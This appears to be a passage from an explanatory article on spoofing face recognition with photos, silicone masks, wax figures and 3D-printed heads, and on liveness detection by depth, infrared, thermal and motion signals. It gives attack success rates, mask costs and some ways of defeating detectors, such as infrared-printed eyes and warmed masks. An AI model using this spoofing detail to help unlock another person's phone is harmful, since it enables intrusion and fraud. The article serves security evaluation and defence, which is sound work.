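| FaceNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.6% (16.4–29.9%) | 20.4% | 27.5% |
| LightCNN | 3.0% | 3.6% | 42.1% (34.4–50.2%) | 44.4% | 37.3% |
| VGG-Face | 4.2% | 3.6% | 57.9% (49.8–65.6%) | 56.5% | 60.8% |

LightCNN and VGG-Face accepted masks about 14 times as often as they accepted ordinary pictures of a different person. FaceNet accepted no such pictures in this test, so the ratio can't be calculated for it. Most mask scores fell between those of strangers and those of genuine users on all three networks, even FaceNet, which rejected more than three quarters of the attacks.

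The researchers found no significant difference in attackers' success between silicone masks worn by a living person and mounted ones, as one would expect from a system that compares appearance. Neither kind showed the eyes of the person whose face it copied. But the samples were so small that the comparison could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

LightCNN accepted 48.7% of the mask attacks under ceiling lights, which gave fairly even light, and 27.5% with a single lamp on the left. It accepted 46.3% with the lamp on the right, so light from one side doesn't by itself explain the drop.

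The main limitation is that there were only six masks. The confidence intervals appear to count each of the 160 videos as a separate attempt, although they all show the same six masks. Results for another set of masks could fall well outside those intervals.

The researchers also set each network's threshold after the fact, choosing the one that best separated genuine users from strangers in the same data. An operator has to choose a threshold in advance and would usually pick a much stricter one, which fewer masks would pass. LightCNN and VGG-Face ran at false match rates of 3.0% and 4.2%, while some of the border comparisons in NIST's table use 0.0001%.

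### Why flat photographs did better

The same three networks accepted flat copies almost every time. Mohammadi and colleagues used three public collections of attack videos, in which people presented printed photographs, or photos and videos on phones, tablets and a monitor. On a combined set of these attacks, the IAPMR was 99.9% for FaceNet, 99.8% for LightCNN and 97.0% for VGG-Face, at thresholds the researchers had set beforehand on data from other people.

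In the same test, the networks accepted genuine users 99.5%, 98.6% and 98.0% of the time, so they accepted a photograph or screen about as often as the person.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the silicone masks did worse because they were less realistic than the photographs. The recogniser receives a flat image in either case, although a mask would look more lifelike than a sheet of paper to someone in the room. A photograph of a face already contains the right colours and outline, and the shading of the real nose and cheeks. Printing it and filming the print mainly change the contrast, sharpness and overall tint, which also vary between cameras and rooms. Leroy and colleagues found that their networks were least sensitive to contrast and lighting.

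A mask maker has to rebuild the face, and a jaw that is slightly too wide or an eyebrow painted slightly too high changes the properties the network uses to tell people apart. The eyes are also a problem because the region around them often contributes most to a match, and a mask has either glass eyes or the wearer's own.

The two tests used different people, cameras and ways of setting the threshold, so the exact gap means little. But it ranges from 39 percentage points for VGG-Face to 77 for FaceNet, probably too much for these differences alone to explain. Attackers still have a reason to use replicas, because many liveness checks detect signs of a flat surface.

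### Rigid masks made from photographs

A mask can match a person's face without copying its shape exactly. *Spoofing in 2D Face Recognition with 3D Masks and Anti-spoofing with Kinect* (Erdogmus and Marcel, 2013) introduced 3DMAD, the first public collection of mask attacks. A commercial service printed hard resin masks of 17 people in colour. It estimated the shape of each face from three photographs, so the shape was only approximately right. The collection's 255 ten-second videos show the real people and one attacker wearing each of the masks.

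The recogniser used a method that predates deep learning. It divided the face into small blocks, described the pattern of light and dark in each, and used a statistical model to remove differences between recording sessions. Its designers built in by hand the same tolerance for these differences that a neural network learns in training. Erdogmus and Marcel also reduced each face to 64 by 64 grey pixels, which left little trace of the resin.

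The experimenters set the threshold on five people and tested it on five others. The system accepted 65.70% of the mask attempts. It accepted 1.06% of impostor attempts when only strangers were counted and 13.99% when mask attempts were included. The combined figure depends on how many mask attempts the experimenters include, so the separate rate for masks is more informative.

Some masks worked much better than others. Erdogmus and Marcel think this may depend on the person and on how accurate the reconstructed shape was. The test group had only five people, so one or two unusually good masks could have raised the average considerably.

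A follow-up paper, *Spoofing Face Recognition with 3D Masks* (Erdogmus and Marcel, 2014), compares these masks with an older, private set of 16 that the company Morpho had printed from 3D scans. The Morpho masks were accurate in shape but had grey surfaces. Kose and colleagues had found them highly effective against both a recogniser that used flat images and one that used measured 3D shape. The missing colour mattered less than it might seem, because the scanner also photographed real faces in grey.

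Erdogmus and Marcel criticise part of that earlier work because the system had to choose someone from its gallery. In such a test, a mask succeeds if it looks more like its target than like anyone else in the gallery, however poor the likeness. The network trained on rendered faces, which had to choose among 2,000 names, had the same problem. The earlier tests also counted comparisons between a mask and people it didn't copy, although no attacker would make a mask of one person and claim to be another. Erdogmus and Marcel recommend comparing each mask only with its target, using the threshold that separates genuine users from strangers.

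### Two commercial products

The networks in the 2018 silicone test were academic ones. In 2019, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *Custom silicone Face Masks*, reported a similar test of two products in wide use, Neurotechnology's VeriLook and Cognitec's FaceVACS. They used eight masks made by the same process and at the same price, all mounted on stands with artificial eyes. They photographed the masks and the eight real people indoors, in good light, with three phones. The thresholds were the ones that the two companies recommended, without any adjustment to the new data. At a nominal FMR of 0.1%, the share of mask pictures accepted was:

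| Product | iPhone X | Samsung S7 | Samsung S8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLook | 10.12% | 12.21% | 28.20% |
| FaceVACS | 19.02% | 3.31% | 20.51% |

At a nominal FMR of 0.01%, neither product accepted any mask on any phone. Both still accepted every genuine picture, as they had at the looser threshold. But there were only about 100 genuine comparisons per phone, all with good pictures. A company whose customers photograph themselves in poor light would probably reject some genuine customers at the stricter threshold. There were also only about 200 mask scores per phone, so a true acceptance rate of one or two per cent could have gone unnoticed.

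Ramachandra and colleagues conclude that the commercial products appear less vulnerable than the academic networks. VeriLook's mask scores overlapped heavily with its scores for strangers, while the masks in the 2018 test scored clearly higher than strangers. But LightCNN and VGG-Face were run at false match rates at least 30 times that of the looser commercial setting, which alone could explain much of the difference in acceptance.

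The results also differ widely between the three phones, although the masks were the same. The researchers attribute this mainly to the phones' optics and the conditions in which they took the pictures. They did not test masks worn by a person or masks with the gaps around the eyes disguised, and they say both tests are needed next.

### Wax figures

Wax museums employ skilled makers to copy the faces of people whose photographs are easy to find. *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes 2,200 pairs of faces collected from the web, each showing a celebrity and their wax figure. An extended version, *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2019), describes 2,300 pairs showing 745 people.

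The researchers ran the pairs through three recognisers at their recommended thresholds. OpenFace matched the wax figure to the person in 95.26% of the pairs, Face++ in 94.30% and VeriLook in 81.75%. OpenFace and Face++ matched two pictures of the real person at similar rates. The results for the smaller first collection were almost identical.

VeriLook's lower match rate for wax faces is weak evidence that it is harder to fool. Jia and colleagues explain that VeriLook could not process some of the faces because of their pose or the quality of the wax figure. It also matched fewer pairs of real faces than the other two recognisers.

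In 1,300 of the pairs, the celebrity and the figure appear in the same photograph, often from the unveiling, so the light and camera are identical. The celebrity often copies the figure's pose as well. A real attack would be harder because the enrolment picture comes from another time and place. The other 1,000 pairs are closer to a real attack because they combine separate photographs. Their match rates were only slightly lower, at 93.20% for OpenFace, 91.79% for Face++ and 76.14% for VeriLook.

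The wax figures also show the limits of a strict threshold. At a nominal error rate of 0.001%, Face++ still accepted more than 90% of the wax figures. That setting is ten times stricter than the one at which the two commercial products rejected every silicone mask. At a nominal FMR of 0.1%, VeriLook accepted 10% to 28% of the silicone mask pictures and about 82% of the wax figures. The quality of the copy probably explains much of this gap, but the pictures also differed. Nobody presented the wax figures to a live camera, and photographs posted online may favour the best figures and the most flattering angles. Some of the celebrities may also have been in the recognisers' training data.

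Jia and colleagues also showed faces from the collection to 20 volunteers and asked whether each was real. The volunteers mistook 27.39% of the wax faces for real ones and 15.31% of the real faces for wax. This is much better than chance, so the photographs do contain some evidence of the material.

### Plaster casts and death masks

An unpainted plaster cast should match less well than any of these copies, even though its shape may be more accurate. In the brightness formula, plaster gives nearly the right $\alpha$ everywhere but the same high $\rho$ for skin, lips and eyebrows. An image of the cast therefore shows only the outline and shading of the face, like the colourless faces that Lee and colleagues' photograph-trained networks failed on. A silicone mask made from a cast takes its shape from the cast, and the maker adds the missing colour by hand.

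A death mask, a cast taken from the face of someone who has died, usually has closed eyes. The eyelids hide the colour and outline of the eyes, in the region that often matters most for matching. They may also cause errors in the landmark program, which uses the corners of the eyes to align the picture.

None of the tests described here measured how often unpainted casts match. Erdogmus and Marcel mention an earlier collection of 20 masks in various materials, four of them plaster. Those masks did not copy real people, so they could not be tested for a match.

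### Are more accurate recognisers easier to deceive?

Researchers have often suspected that more accurate face recognisers are more vulnerable to presentation attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a European research project, TABULA RASA, which found that this tended to be true. The idea is plausible because a system that better tolerates bad light and old photographs might also better tolerate the flaws of a copy.

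The researchers tested the three academic networks on both flat copies and silicone masks, which allows a small check. The error in this table is the average of the FMR and the FNMR in each test, so a lower error means a more accurate recogniser.

| Network | Error, photo and screen test | IAPMR, photos and screens | Error, silicone test | IAPMR, silicone masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 22.6% |
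| LightCNN | 1.2% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 42.1% |
| VGG-Face | 1.2% | 97.0% | 3.9% | 57.9% |

The most accurate network was also the easiest to deceive with photographs and screens, though by a tiny margin. But FaceNet, which made the fewest ordinary errors in the tests with silicone masks, also accepted the fewest masks, and the differences between networks were large.

Both results make sense if we consider two extremes, a perfect copy and a very poor one. A perfect copy produces the same images as the person, so the system accepts both equally often, and the IAPMR equals 1 − FNMR. A better recogniser has a lower FNMR, so it accepts more perfect copies. A very poor copy looks like somebody else, so its IAPMR is close to the FMR, and a better recogniser accepts fewer such copies. Photographs and screens are close to perfect copies, as their acceptance rates show. The silicone masks of 2018 were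 in between, with errors of shape and colouring that could lead a better network to classify them as a different person.

The other tests fit this explanation but can't confirm it. VeriLook matched fewer wax figures than OpenFace and Face++, but also fewer real pairs, as one would expect if the figures were nearly perfect copies. The older recogniser in the 3DMAD test accepted 65.70% of the masks it was shown, while each of the three neural networks accepted a smaller share of the silicone masks. But the masks and thresholds differed between these tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about accuracy.

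The general claim is therefore too simple, because higher accuracy helps an attacker with an excellent copy but can hinder one with a mediocre copy. A proper test would run the same set of replicas, from crude to excellent, through many recognisers at the same false match rate. None of these studies did that, and all of their recognisers date from 2019 or earlier, well before the 2026 mask attacks on phones and open models.

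## Have casts and masks opened real devices?

The laboratory tests ran only the recognisers, on pictures the researchers had already taken. To unlock a phone on sale, a replica has to get past the phone's own camera, often liveness detection, and sometimes a limit on failed tries. Journalists, a security company, consumer organisations and a group of academics have tried replicas and photographs on such phones. Several replicas worked, though the best-known success is also the most disputed.

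### What Face ID does

The early tests centred on Face ID, which Apple introduced with the iPhone X in November 2017. Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), a white paper from that month, describes the steps of an unlock:

1. When the phone wakes, its camera looks for a face and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the phone. The owner can turn this attention check off, and it is also off when VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind people, is on.
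2. The phone projects more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the face and reads them to build a depth map. It also takes a flat infrared picture.
3. It makes these captures in a random order and projects a dot pattern specific to that device, to counter both physical copies and injected images.
4. A neural network turns the depth maps and pictures into an embedding, which the phone compares with the owner's template. Apple trained its matching networks on more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images.

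Apple also trained an additional network to spot spoofing with photos or masks. Apple doesn't say which properties of a copy this network responds to. Apple's *Biometric security* and *Facial matching security*, which cover current phones, describe the same arrangement. Apple may have retrained the networks since 2017, so a mask that worked then might fail now, or vice versa.

Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* notes that a printed or digital photograph lacks the depth information that Face ID matches. A mask or a 3D-printed head has depth, and a good one has nearly the right depth everywhere. To reject it, the phone has to rely on small errors in the copy's shape, its appearance in infrared, the attention check or the anti-spoofing network.

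Apple's figure of less than one in a million for a random person unlocking the phone applies to one enrolled appearance. With two, the chance rises to as much as one in 500,000, according to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*. The risk is higher for twins, lookalike siblings and children under 13, and rises further for them if the owner allows unlocking with a face covering. Apple recommends a passcode to anyone worried about this. None of these documents gives an error rate for attacks with masks. After five failed matches, the phone requires the passcode.

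Face ID also updates its template, which matters when judging the tests. After a successful unlock, the phone may keep the new embedding and use it for a limited number of further unlocks. If a match narrowly fails and the user enters the passcode straight away, the phone captures the face again and adds the new embedding to the template. Someone who holds up a mask, narrowly fails and then types the passcode could therefore enrol the mask, deliberately or by accident.

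### Wired's masks from a face cast

The technology magazine *Wired* began preparing to test Face ID with masks before the iPhone X went on sale. According to iPhone in Canada's *Wired Attempted to Beat Face ID By Reproducing a Human Face*, it hired a professional face-caster, a make-up artist and a biometric hacker to copy the face of its reviewer David Pierce, and spent over 1,000 dollars on materials. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the make-up artist spent 17 hours inserting thousands of eyebrow hairs with a needle. The masks also had eyeholes, but none of them unlocked the phone.

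Wired's failure is informative because a cast gives an accurate shape, and eyeholes can leave the wearer's living eyes visible. But it doesn't show that the anti-spoofing network stopped the masks, which may not have looked enough like Pierce to match. A phone shows only whether it has unlocked, so a tester can't tell whether a mask failed to match or matched but failed the liveness check. In the laboratory, two commercial recognisers with no liveness check rejected every silicone mask at a false match rate of 0.01%, and Apple's stated rate is a hundred times lower.

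*The Wall Street Journal* fooled Face ID, but only with eight-year-old identical triplets, according to KQED. Apple's warnings about siblings and age both apply to these children. They also had living faces, so anti-spoofing was no obstacle.

### Bkav's composite masks

On 10 November 2017, a week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav published a video of a mask unlocking one. Bkav's *Face ID beaten by mask, not an effective security measure* (2017), which collects the company's statements from that month, puts the cost of the mask at about 150 dollars. The mask looked nothing like Wired's. It had a 3D-printed frame, a silicone nose, flat printed pictures of the eyes and a hand-made covering for the large areas of skin. An artist made the nose, but it wasn't quite right, so Bkav's staff altered it until the phone unlocked.

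Ngo Tuan Anh, a vice-president of Bkav, then demonstrated the mask to Reuters, whose report Fortune published as *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017). He unlocked the phone several times, first with his own face and then with the mask, and it appeared to work each time. But he declined to start again with a fresh enrolment, explaining that the phone and the mask had to be at very specific angles and that the mask needed refining, which could take up to nine hours. He said the research had taken about a week and included many failures. Apple declined to comment.

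Sceptics suspected that Face ID had been trained on the mask beforehand. MacDailyNews' *We wouldn't worry about someone spoofing your iPhone X's Face ID* (2017) quotes a journalist, Hatmaker, who thought this was the most obvious way to fake the video. NPR, the American public radio network, could not verify the video independently.

Bkav replied that its staff had followed a rule of "absolutely no passcode" while making the mask. If so, the phone could not have added the mask to its template after a near miss, which requires a passcode. But the phone can also keep an embedding after a successful unlock without a passcode, so the first unlock with the mask could have made later ones easier. The repeated demonstrations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although the first unlock would still have been a real success.

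The rule is also hard to reconcile with many failed attempts, since the phone requires a passcode after five. The owner might have avoided this by unlocking the phone with his own face between attempts, but Bkav did not say that he did. When asked about the limit, Bkav answered that the research was a proof of concept and that only a real attack would have to stay within five attempts.

Bkav also argued that the phone hadn't learned the mask, because the mask worked in only one position and a phone that had learned it would open from other positions too. This isn't conclusive. Embeddings vary with the angle of the head, so one stored from a single capture might help most when the mask is at the same angle again.

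On 27 November, Bkav published a second video that answered the main objection. The new mask cost about 200 dollars and was made of stone powder, with printed infrared pictures of the eyes glued on. MacRumors' *iPhone X Face ID Again Unlocked With Mask* (2017) describes how the demonstrator reset Face ID on camera, enrolled his own face and showed that the attention settings were on. He then unlocked the phone with his face and, on the first try, with the mask. The phone had no earlier history from which it could have learned the mask.

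The second video is much better evidence than the first, but it shows only one success and was filmed by a company that sells security services and its own phones. Bkav did not say how many masks or enrolments had failed before that recording, so nobody can work out a success rate. If the video is genuine, it shows that a mask could open an iPhone X with the attention check on, but not that an attacker with five tries would usually succeed.

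Bkav attributed its success to how Apple had trained the anti-spoofing network. At the launch, Apple's Phil Schiller had shown masks by Hollywood mask makers that his engineers used for training. Bkav argued that a network trained on real faces and complete masks would handle a mixture of the two poorly. Bkav did not test this explanation separately.

The infrared camera may be a simpler reason why a crude mask could do better than Wired's careful ones. A make-up artist matches skin and eyebrows as they look in visible light, but the result can look wrong in infrared. Bkav printed the eyes from infrared pictures and chose stone powder because it scored higher than the paper tape used on its first mask.

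### The printed head from Forbes

In December 2018, Thomas Brewster of *Forbes* tried to unlock five phones with a life-size copy of his own head. *Forbes Fools Android with 3D Printed Head* describes how Backface, a company in Birmingham, made it. Fifty cameras photographed him at the same moment, and software combined the pictures into a 3D model. The company corrected errors in the model, including a missing nose (Sophos News, 2018), and printed it in gypsum powder. The head cost just over 300 pounds and took a few days to make.

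Brewster enrolled his real face on an iPhone X and four Android phones: an LG G7 ThinQ, two Samsung models and a OnePlus. The head unlocked all four Android phones, but Whittaker (2018) reports that the iPhone X did not unlock.

Hackaday's *3D Printed Head Can Unlock Your Phone* (2018) notes that some of the Android phones opened only after Brewster changed the angle and the lighting. The settings also mattered, because some phones offered both a fast scan and a slower, safer one. The test shows that the head could open each of the four phones, but not how often it worked. A thief could make the same adjustments unless the phone locked after a few failures.

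Few disputed the result. Several of the phones displayed a warning at enrolment that face unlock may be less secure than other methods, and the manufacturers repeated this in their replies. They described face unlock as a convenience, closer to swiping the screen than to entering a PIN.

The iPhone X passed this test but, as with Wired's, it is unclear why. The head had the right general shape, so the depth map alone is unlikely to explain the result, and any of the other defences might have stopped it. One head from one printing company is also weak evidence of how the phone would handle better copies.

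### Printed photographs as a baseline

A printed photo of the owner can unlock some phones, so an attacker doesn't always need a printed head. The British consumer organisation Which? tests phones for this weakness. Its *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* reports that a printed photo unlocked 19 of the 48 new phones in the first round of tests, or 40%.

Which?'s *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports a worse total for later tests, with photos unlocking 133 of the 208 phones tested since October 2022, or 64%. The share was 53% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. For 2025, Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* gives only a "13 percent improvement", which would mean that about 63% of phones failed if the improvement is relative to the 2024 share, or 59% if it is in percentage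 points.

These are shares of phone models, not of attempts, and they depend on which models the laboratory tested each year. They don't show what proportion of phones in use a photo would open, but another count points the same way. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that a Consumers' Association fooled 92 of 133 phones (69%) with a photo, against 43% three years earlier. The 133 phones were tested since June 2023 and still on sale in July 2026, and some may also be in Which?'s total.

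A phone's price is a poor guide to how easily its face recognition can be fooled. A 1,300-euro Oppo and the 1,250-euro Samsung S25 Ultra both failed, and Apple and Google were the only brands with no failures. Which?'s *Face recognition on phones easily fooled* lists iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models as the exceptions. Samsung's Galaxy S26 also passed, according to Biometric Update.

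These results fit the laboratory finding that recognisers accept flat copies almost as often as the real person. If a phone has no effective check for flat images, it matters little in practice whether a cast or mask would also open it.

A thief who unlocks a phone this way does not gain access to everything on it, because banking apps and digital wallets on Android no longer accept this kind of flat-image face unlock as secure authentication. But Biometric Update notes that the thief could read text messages and send emails, and so reset passwords for other services.

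### Mask attacks on twelve devices in 2026

*UiAs* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of masks on consumer devices. The researchers, who were developing a liveness detector based on radar and sound, tested three popular models from each of four large manufacturers, including phones and tablets. For each device, the owner enrolled with their real face, and then another person wearing a mask of the owner tried to unlock it. The researchers made 30 attempts per device.

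They also ran the masks through four open-source recognisers. A flat attack is a conventional one, such as presenting a printed photo or a picture on a screen.

| Target | Did a flat attack work? | Mask attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, maker A | No | 63.33% |
| Smartphones, maker B | No | 83.33% |
| Smartphones, maker C | No | 36.67% |
| Tablets, maker D | No | 73.33% |
| ArcFace | Yes | 95.61% |
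| GhostFaceNet | Yes | 92.34% |
| AdaFace | No | 86.21% |
| FaceNet | No | 56.32% |

The average for the four manufacturers was 64.17%. Flat attacks failed on their devices, so they had some protection that most phones in the Which? tests lacked. The result is more serious than the Forbes test because the masks got past defences that stopped photos.

Even the lowest rate would be a problem in practice. Suppose a phone allows five tries, as Apple's does, and each has a 36.67% chance of success. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is

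$$1 - (1 - 0.3667)^5 \approx 0.90.$$

Real attempts with the same mask in the same light are probably not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but an attacker could still expect a better than 36.67% chance of success.

Chen and colleagues withhold manufacturer and model names to avoid helping attackers, and they don't give the sensor types. Readers therefore can't tell whether any of the devices measured depth or whether any were iPhones, so the results neither confirm nor refute Bkav's claim about Face ID.

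The small number of different masks is a larger weakness. The equipment description lists only one custom silicone mask of a real person, one of the authors, along with a generic silicone mask and masks in latex and resin. If the attacks on devices used only that custom mask, all the results depend on how well one manufacturer copied one face. The earlier laboratory tests found large differences between masks of different people, so masks of other faces might give quite different rates.

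The number of attempts behind each percentage is also unclear. Three devices with 30 attempts each would make 90 per manufacturer, but all four rates are exact thirtieths (19, 25, 11 and 22 out of 30), which would be somewhat coincidental with 90 attempts. The percentages may come from 30 attempts per manufacturer. If so, and if the attempts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 54% for maker C and from about 66% to 93% for maker B. The difference between those two would still be too large to attribute to chance, but the order of the others would be uncertain.

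The figures for the open-source recognisers are harder to interpret. Flat attacks failed on two of them, including FaceNet, which had accepted nearly every flat copy in the earlier laboratory test. Chen and colleagues don't describe the flat copies, and they don't give the recognisers' match thresholds or the number of attempts. Without a threshold, readers can't tell whether ArcFace's 95.61% reflects an excellent mask or a lenient setting, and a comparison with the 2018 laboratory match rates would mean little.

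A customised mask of this kind costs about 2,000 dollars, roughly ten times what Bkav says its second mask cost. That is still a small sum to someone who wants the contents of a particular executive's phone.

### Masks in actual crimes

In all of these tests, the person whose face was copied took part. Pierce worked with Wired's face-caster, Brewster stood in front of fifty cameras, and Chen and colleagues copied one of their own team. A criminal would usually have to copy the face without the victim's help, and would also need the victim's phone. Bkav claims that hidden cameras in a room could photograph someone from enough angles in a few seconds, and Chen and colleagues assume the attacker uses pictures from social media. Neither describes a successful attack on someone who had not cooperated.

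The evidence that criminals have used masks against automatic checks is weak. Chen and colleagues list reports of mask attacks on mobile banking, remote identity verification, access control and border inspection, but they don't describe the masks or say whether they copied a specific person. They also don't say whether a machine or an official made the decision, and at a border or in a video interview it could be either. The list is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't establish that a replica has passed a particular automatic system in a crime.

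The two cases they describe in slightly more detail involved deceiving people. In 2010, a bank robber in the United States wore a realistic mask, which led police to arrest an innocent person. In a later fraud, someone used a mask to impersonate the French defence minister, and the losses were in the tens of millions. Neither crime required the mask to match a stored template. The fraudster only had to convince people who expected to see the minister, and a voice, a plausible story and the authority of the office can all help. A face recogniser isn't influenced by any of these, but it also can't detect that a minister's request for money is suspicious.

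## Which physical signals separate living skin from a copy?

A mask that matches a person's template is still made of paper, resin, latex or silicone. These materials have no blood supply, produce no heat of their own and reflect infrared light differently from skin. Liveness detectors detect these differences with extra sensors or by filming the face for several seconds with an ordinary camera.

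### Depth

A depth sensor measures how far each point of the face is from the device. Structured light, the method behind Face ID's infrared dots, projects a known pattern and records it with a camera a few centimetres to the side. The closer the surface, the further each dot shifts sideways in the picture:

$$d = \frac{f\,b}{z}$$

Here $d$ is the shift in pixels, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $b$ is the distance between projector and camera, and $z$ is the distance to the surface. With $f = 600$ and $b = 50$ mm, a dot on a cheek 400 mm away shifts by 75 pixels, and a dot on the tip of the nose, 25 mm closer, shifts by 80. On a photograph held up to the sensor, every dot shifts by about 75 pixels, or by an amount that changes steadily across the sheet if it is tilted, so the dots on the nose don't stand out from those around them.

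A time-of-flight sensor instead measures how long light takes to reach the face and return. The round trip to the nose is 50 mm shorter than the trip to the cheek, so light from the nose returns about 0.17 billionths of a second sooner. Many sensors measure this indirectly by making the light flicker, say 100 million times a second, and comparing the timing of the flicker in the returning light with that in the outgoing light. At that rate, the flickers returning from the nose and cheek are 6 degrees apart in a 360-degree cycle.

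Both methods stop flat photographs and screens, but a face cast has the right depth. Chen and colleagues cite a manufacturing accuracy of about 1.66 mm for recent masks. In the structured-light example, an error of that size moves a dot by only 0.3 pixels.

*Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (George, Mostaani and colleagues, 2019) compared depth with other signals on 347 recordings of real faces and 1,332 of attacks, which included prints, tablet screens, mannequin heads, and hard and silicone masks. A network using only depth accepted 11.77% of the attacks and rejected 0.31% of the genuine images. Two simpler methods accepted 43% and 65% of the attacks using the same depth data, so accuracy depended on the software as well as the sensor.

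Depth measurements can expose a mask with an inaccurate shape. George and colleagues cite an average error of 1.27% for a depth-based detector on the hard resin masks in the 3DMAD dataset. Those masks were only roughly accurate, so a mask made from a cast would probably be harder to detect.

### Near-infrared and short-wave infrared

Near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red, at roughly 700 to 1,000 nanometres (nm). Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs less of it than of visible light, so paint that matches skin to the eye may look too dark or too bright in an infrared image. Phone and tablet screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a face shown on one largely disappears. In George and colleagues' comparison, a system using only near-infrared images accepted 5.03% of attacks, less than half the rate for depth, and rejected no genuine images.

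An attacker can choose materials to suit this camera, as Bkav did when it glued printed infrared pictures of the eyes onto its mask.

Short-wave infrared has longer wavelengths, at which water makes a large difference. Water absorbs light strongly near 1,430 nm, so moist skin looks very dark there, while dry paper or plastic does not. Heusch, George and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks*, built a detector on this effect. Their rig switched banks of LEDs on and off in turn while a camera took seven short-wave infrared pictures, each at a different wavelength and 11 milliseconds after the last. They then combined the pictures in pairs, pixel by pixel:

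$$D = \frac{I_1 - I_2}{I_1 + I_2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the brightness of the same point at two wavelengths, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division removes most of the effect of the lighting. Brightness in the earlier formula was $\rho L\cos\alpha$, so if both lamps are equally strong and shine from the same direction, $L\cos\alpha$ cancels out and only the reflectances $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ remain.

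If skin reflects 5% of the light at 1,450 nm and 30% at 1,200 nm, then $D$ is (0.05 − 0.30) / (0.05 + 0.30) = −0.71. For a mask that reflects 36% and 40% at those wavelengths, $D$ is −0.05. Halving the strength of both lamps changes neither value. $D$ also doesn't depend on the shape of the face, so an accurate cast gives the attacker no advantage here.

Seven wavelengths give 42 ordered pairs. Heusch and colleagues used an automatic search to find the most useful pairs for two neural networks. For one network, comparing 1,450 nm and 1,550 nm each with 1,200 nm was enough to detect impersonation.

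The researchers tested the networks on 440 impersonation attempts with screens, mannequins and masks, and on 182 recordings of 16 real people. The detector caught every attack and rejected 0.9% to 2.2% of the genuine attempts, whichever network it used and whether the pairs came from the search or from earlier fingerprint research. The researchers had set the threshold beforehand on other people. But only 48 of the 440 attempts used flexible silicone masks. A detector that used only colour pictures also did well, letting through 2.0% of the same attacks and rejecting no genuine attempts.

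Disguises that left most of the skin visible were much harder to detect. A short-wave infrared detector missed 94.7% of wigs and 95.7% of temporary facial tattoos, which are invisible at these wavelengths. It also missed 13.8% of make-up attacks. Some make-up attacks were attempts to look like a famous person, and someone who can resemble the target with make-up alone still has real, moist skin.

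A damp coating might also help a mask wearer, because the water would absorb some of the same wavelengths as skin. The attacks that Heusch and colleagues describe did not include such a coating.

### Heat

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it needs no lamp. In a thermal image, a printed photograph or a tablet appears as a nearly uniform rectangle, sometimes with warm marks where someone held it. A mask just out of its box looks darker than a face because it is cooler.

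Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a simple detector on their silicone masks: the average brightness of the face in a thermal image. At one threshold, it passed 7.5% of attacks and rejected 7.5% of genuine users (an equal error rate of 7.5%). At a stricter threshold, it passed 5% of attacks but rejected about 10% of genuine users. Glasses caused some of these rejections because they look dark in a thermal image. Some masks passed because their wearers had warmed them.

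A simple model shows how warm a mask can get. Body heat flows from the skin through the mask and into the room, and each layer resists the flow. Once the temperatures have settled, the outer surface of the mask is at

$$T_m = T_r + (T_s - T_r)\,\frac{R_a}{R_a + R_m + R_g}$$

where $T_r$ is the temperature of the room and $T_s$ that of the skin. $R_a$ is the resistance between the mask's surface and the room, $R_m$ that of the mask, and $R_g$ that of any air trapped behind it. Suppose the skin is at 34 °C, the room is at 22 °C and $R_a = 0.10$. Two millimetres of silicone have a resistance of about 0.01. If the mask sticks to the skin, its surface reaches 32.9 °C, only about a degree below the bare face. A rigid mask with 3 mm of air behind it, for which $R_g$ is about 0.12, reaches only 27.2 °C.

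Kowalski (2020), in *A Study on Presentation Attack Detection in Thermal Infrared*, measured how masks warmed up on 10 people who wore them for 10 minutes. The flexible latex masks, which covered the whole head and neck, warmed up very quickly. The hard 3D-printed masks took much longer and remained distinct from the bare skin around them. The latex let through more than ten times as much thermal radiation as the hard material.

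Kowalski trained eight neural networks to detect masks in thermal images. When the training images included every kind of mask, the networks made almost no errors. However, he split the images at random, so the training and test sets could both contain images of the same person in the same mask.

A stricter test left this kind of latex mask out of training. The networks then accepted between 6% and 37% of these masks as real faces when people had just put them on, and between 9% and 40% after ten minutes. Warming the mask added only two or three percentage points for each network, so for most of them the lack of training on that mask was a bigger problem. When Kowalski left the 3D-printed masks out of training instead, no network accepted more than 4% of them, warm or cold.

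Genuine faces also change temperature. Kowalski found that the networks often rejected people who had just exercised, because sweat cooled the skin unevenly.

George and colleagues heated their masks and some of the mannequin heads with a blower before filming them. Heat was still the best single signal they compared. Using it alone, their system accepted 3.14% of attacks and rejected 0.56% of genuine images.

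### Blinking and turning the head

Some systems prompt the user to blink, open their mouth or turn their head. An ordinary photograph cannot make these movements, and a recorded video will not show the right one if the request is unexpected.

Turning the head also reveals depth to an ordinary camera. If the tip of the nose is 25 mm in front of the cheeks and the head turns by 20 degrees, the nose moves about 8.6 mm sideways relative to the cheeks. If an attacker turns a photograph by 20 degrees, the whole face becomes about 6% narrower, but the nose stays in the middle.

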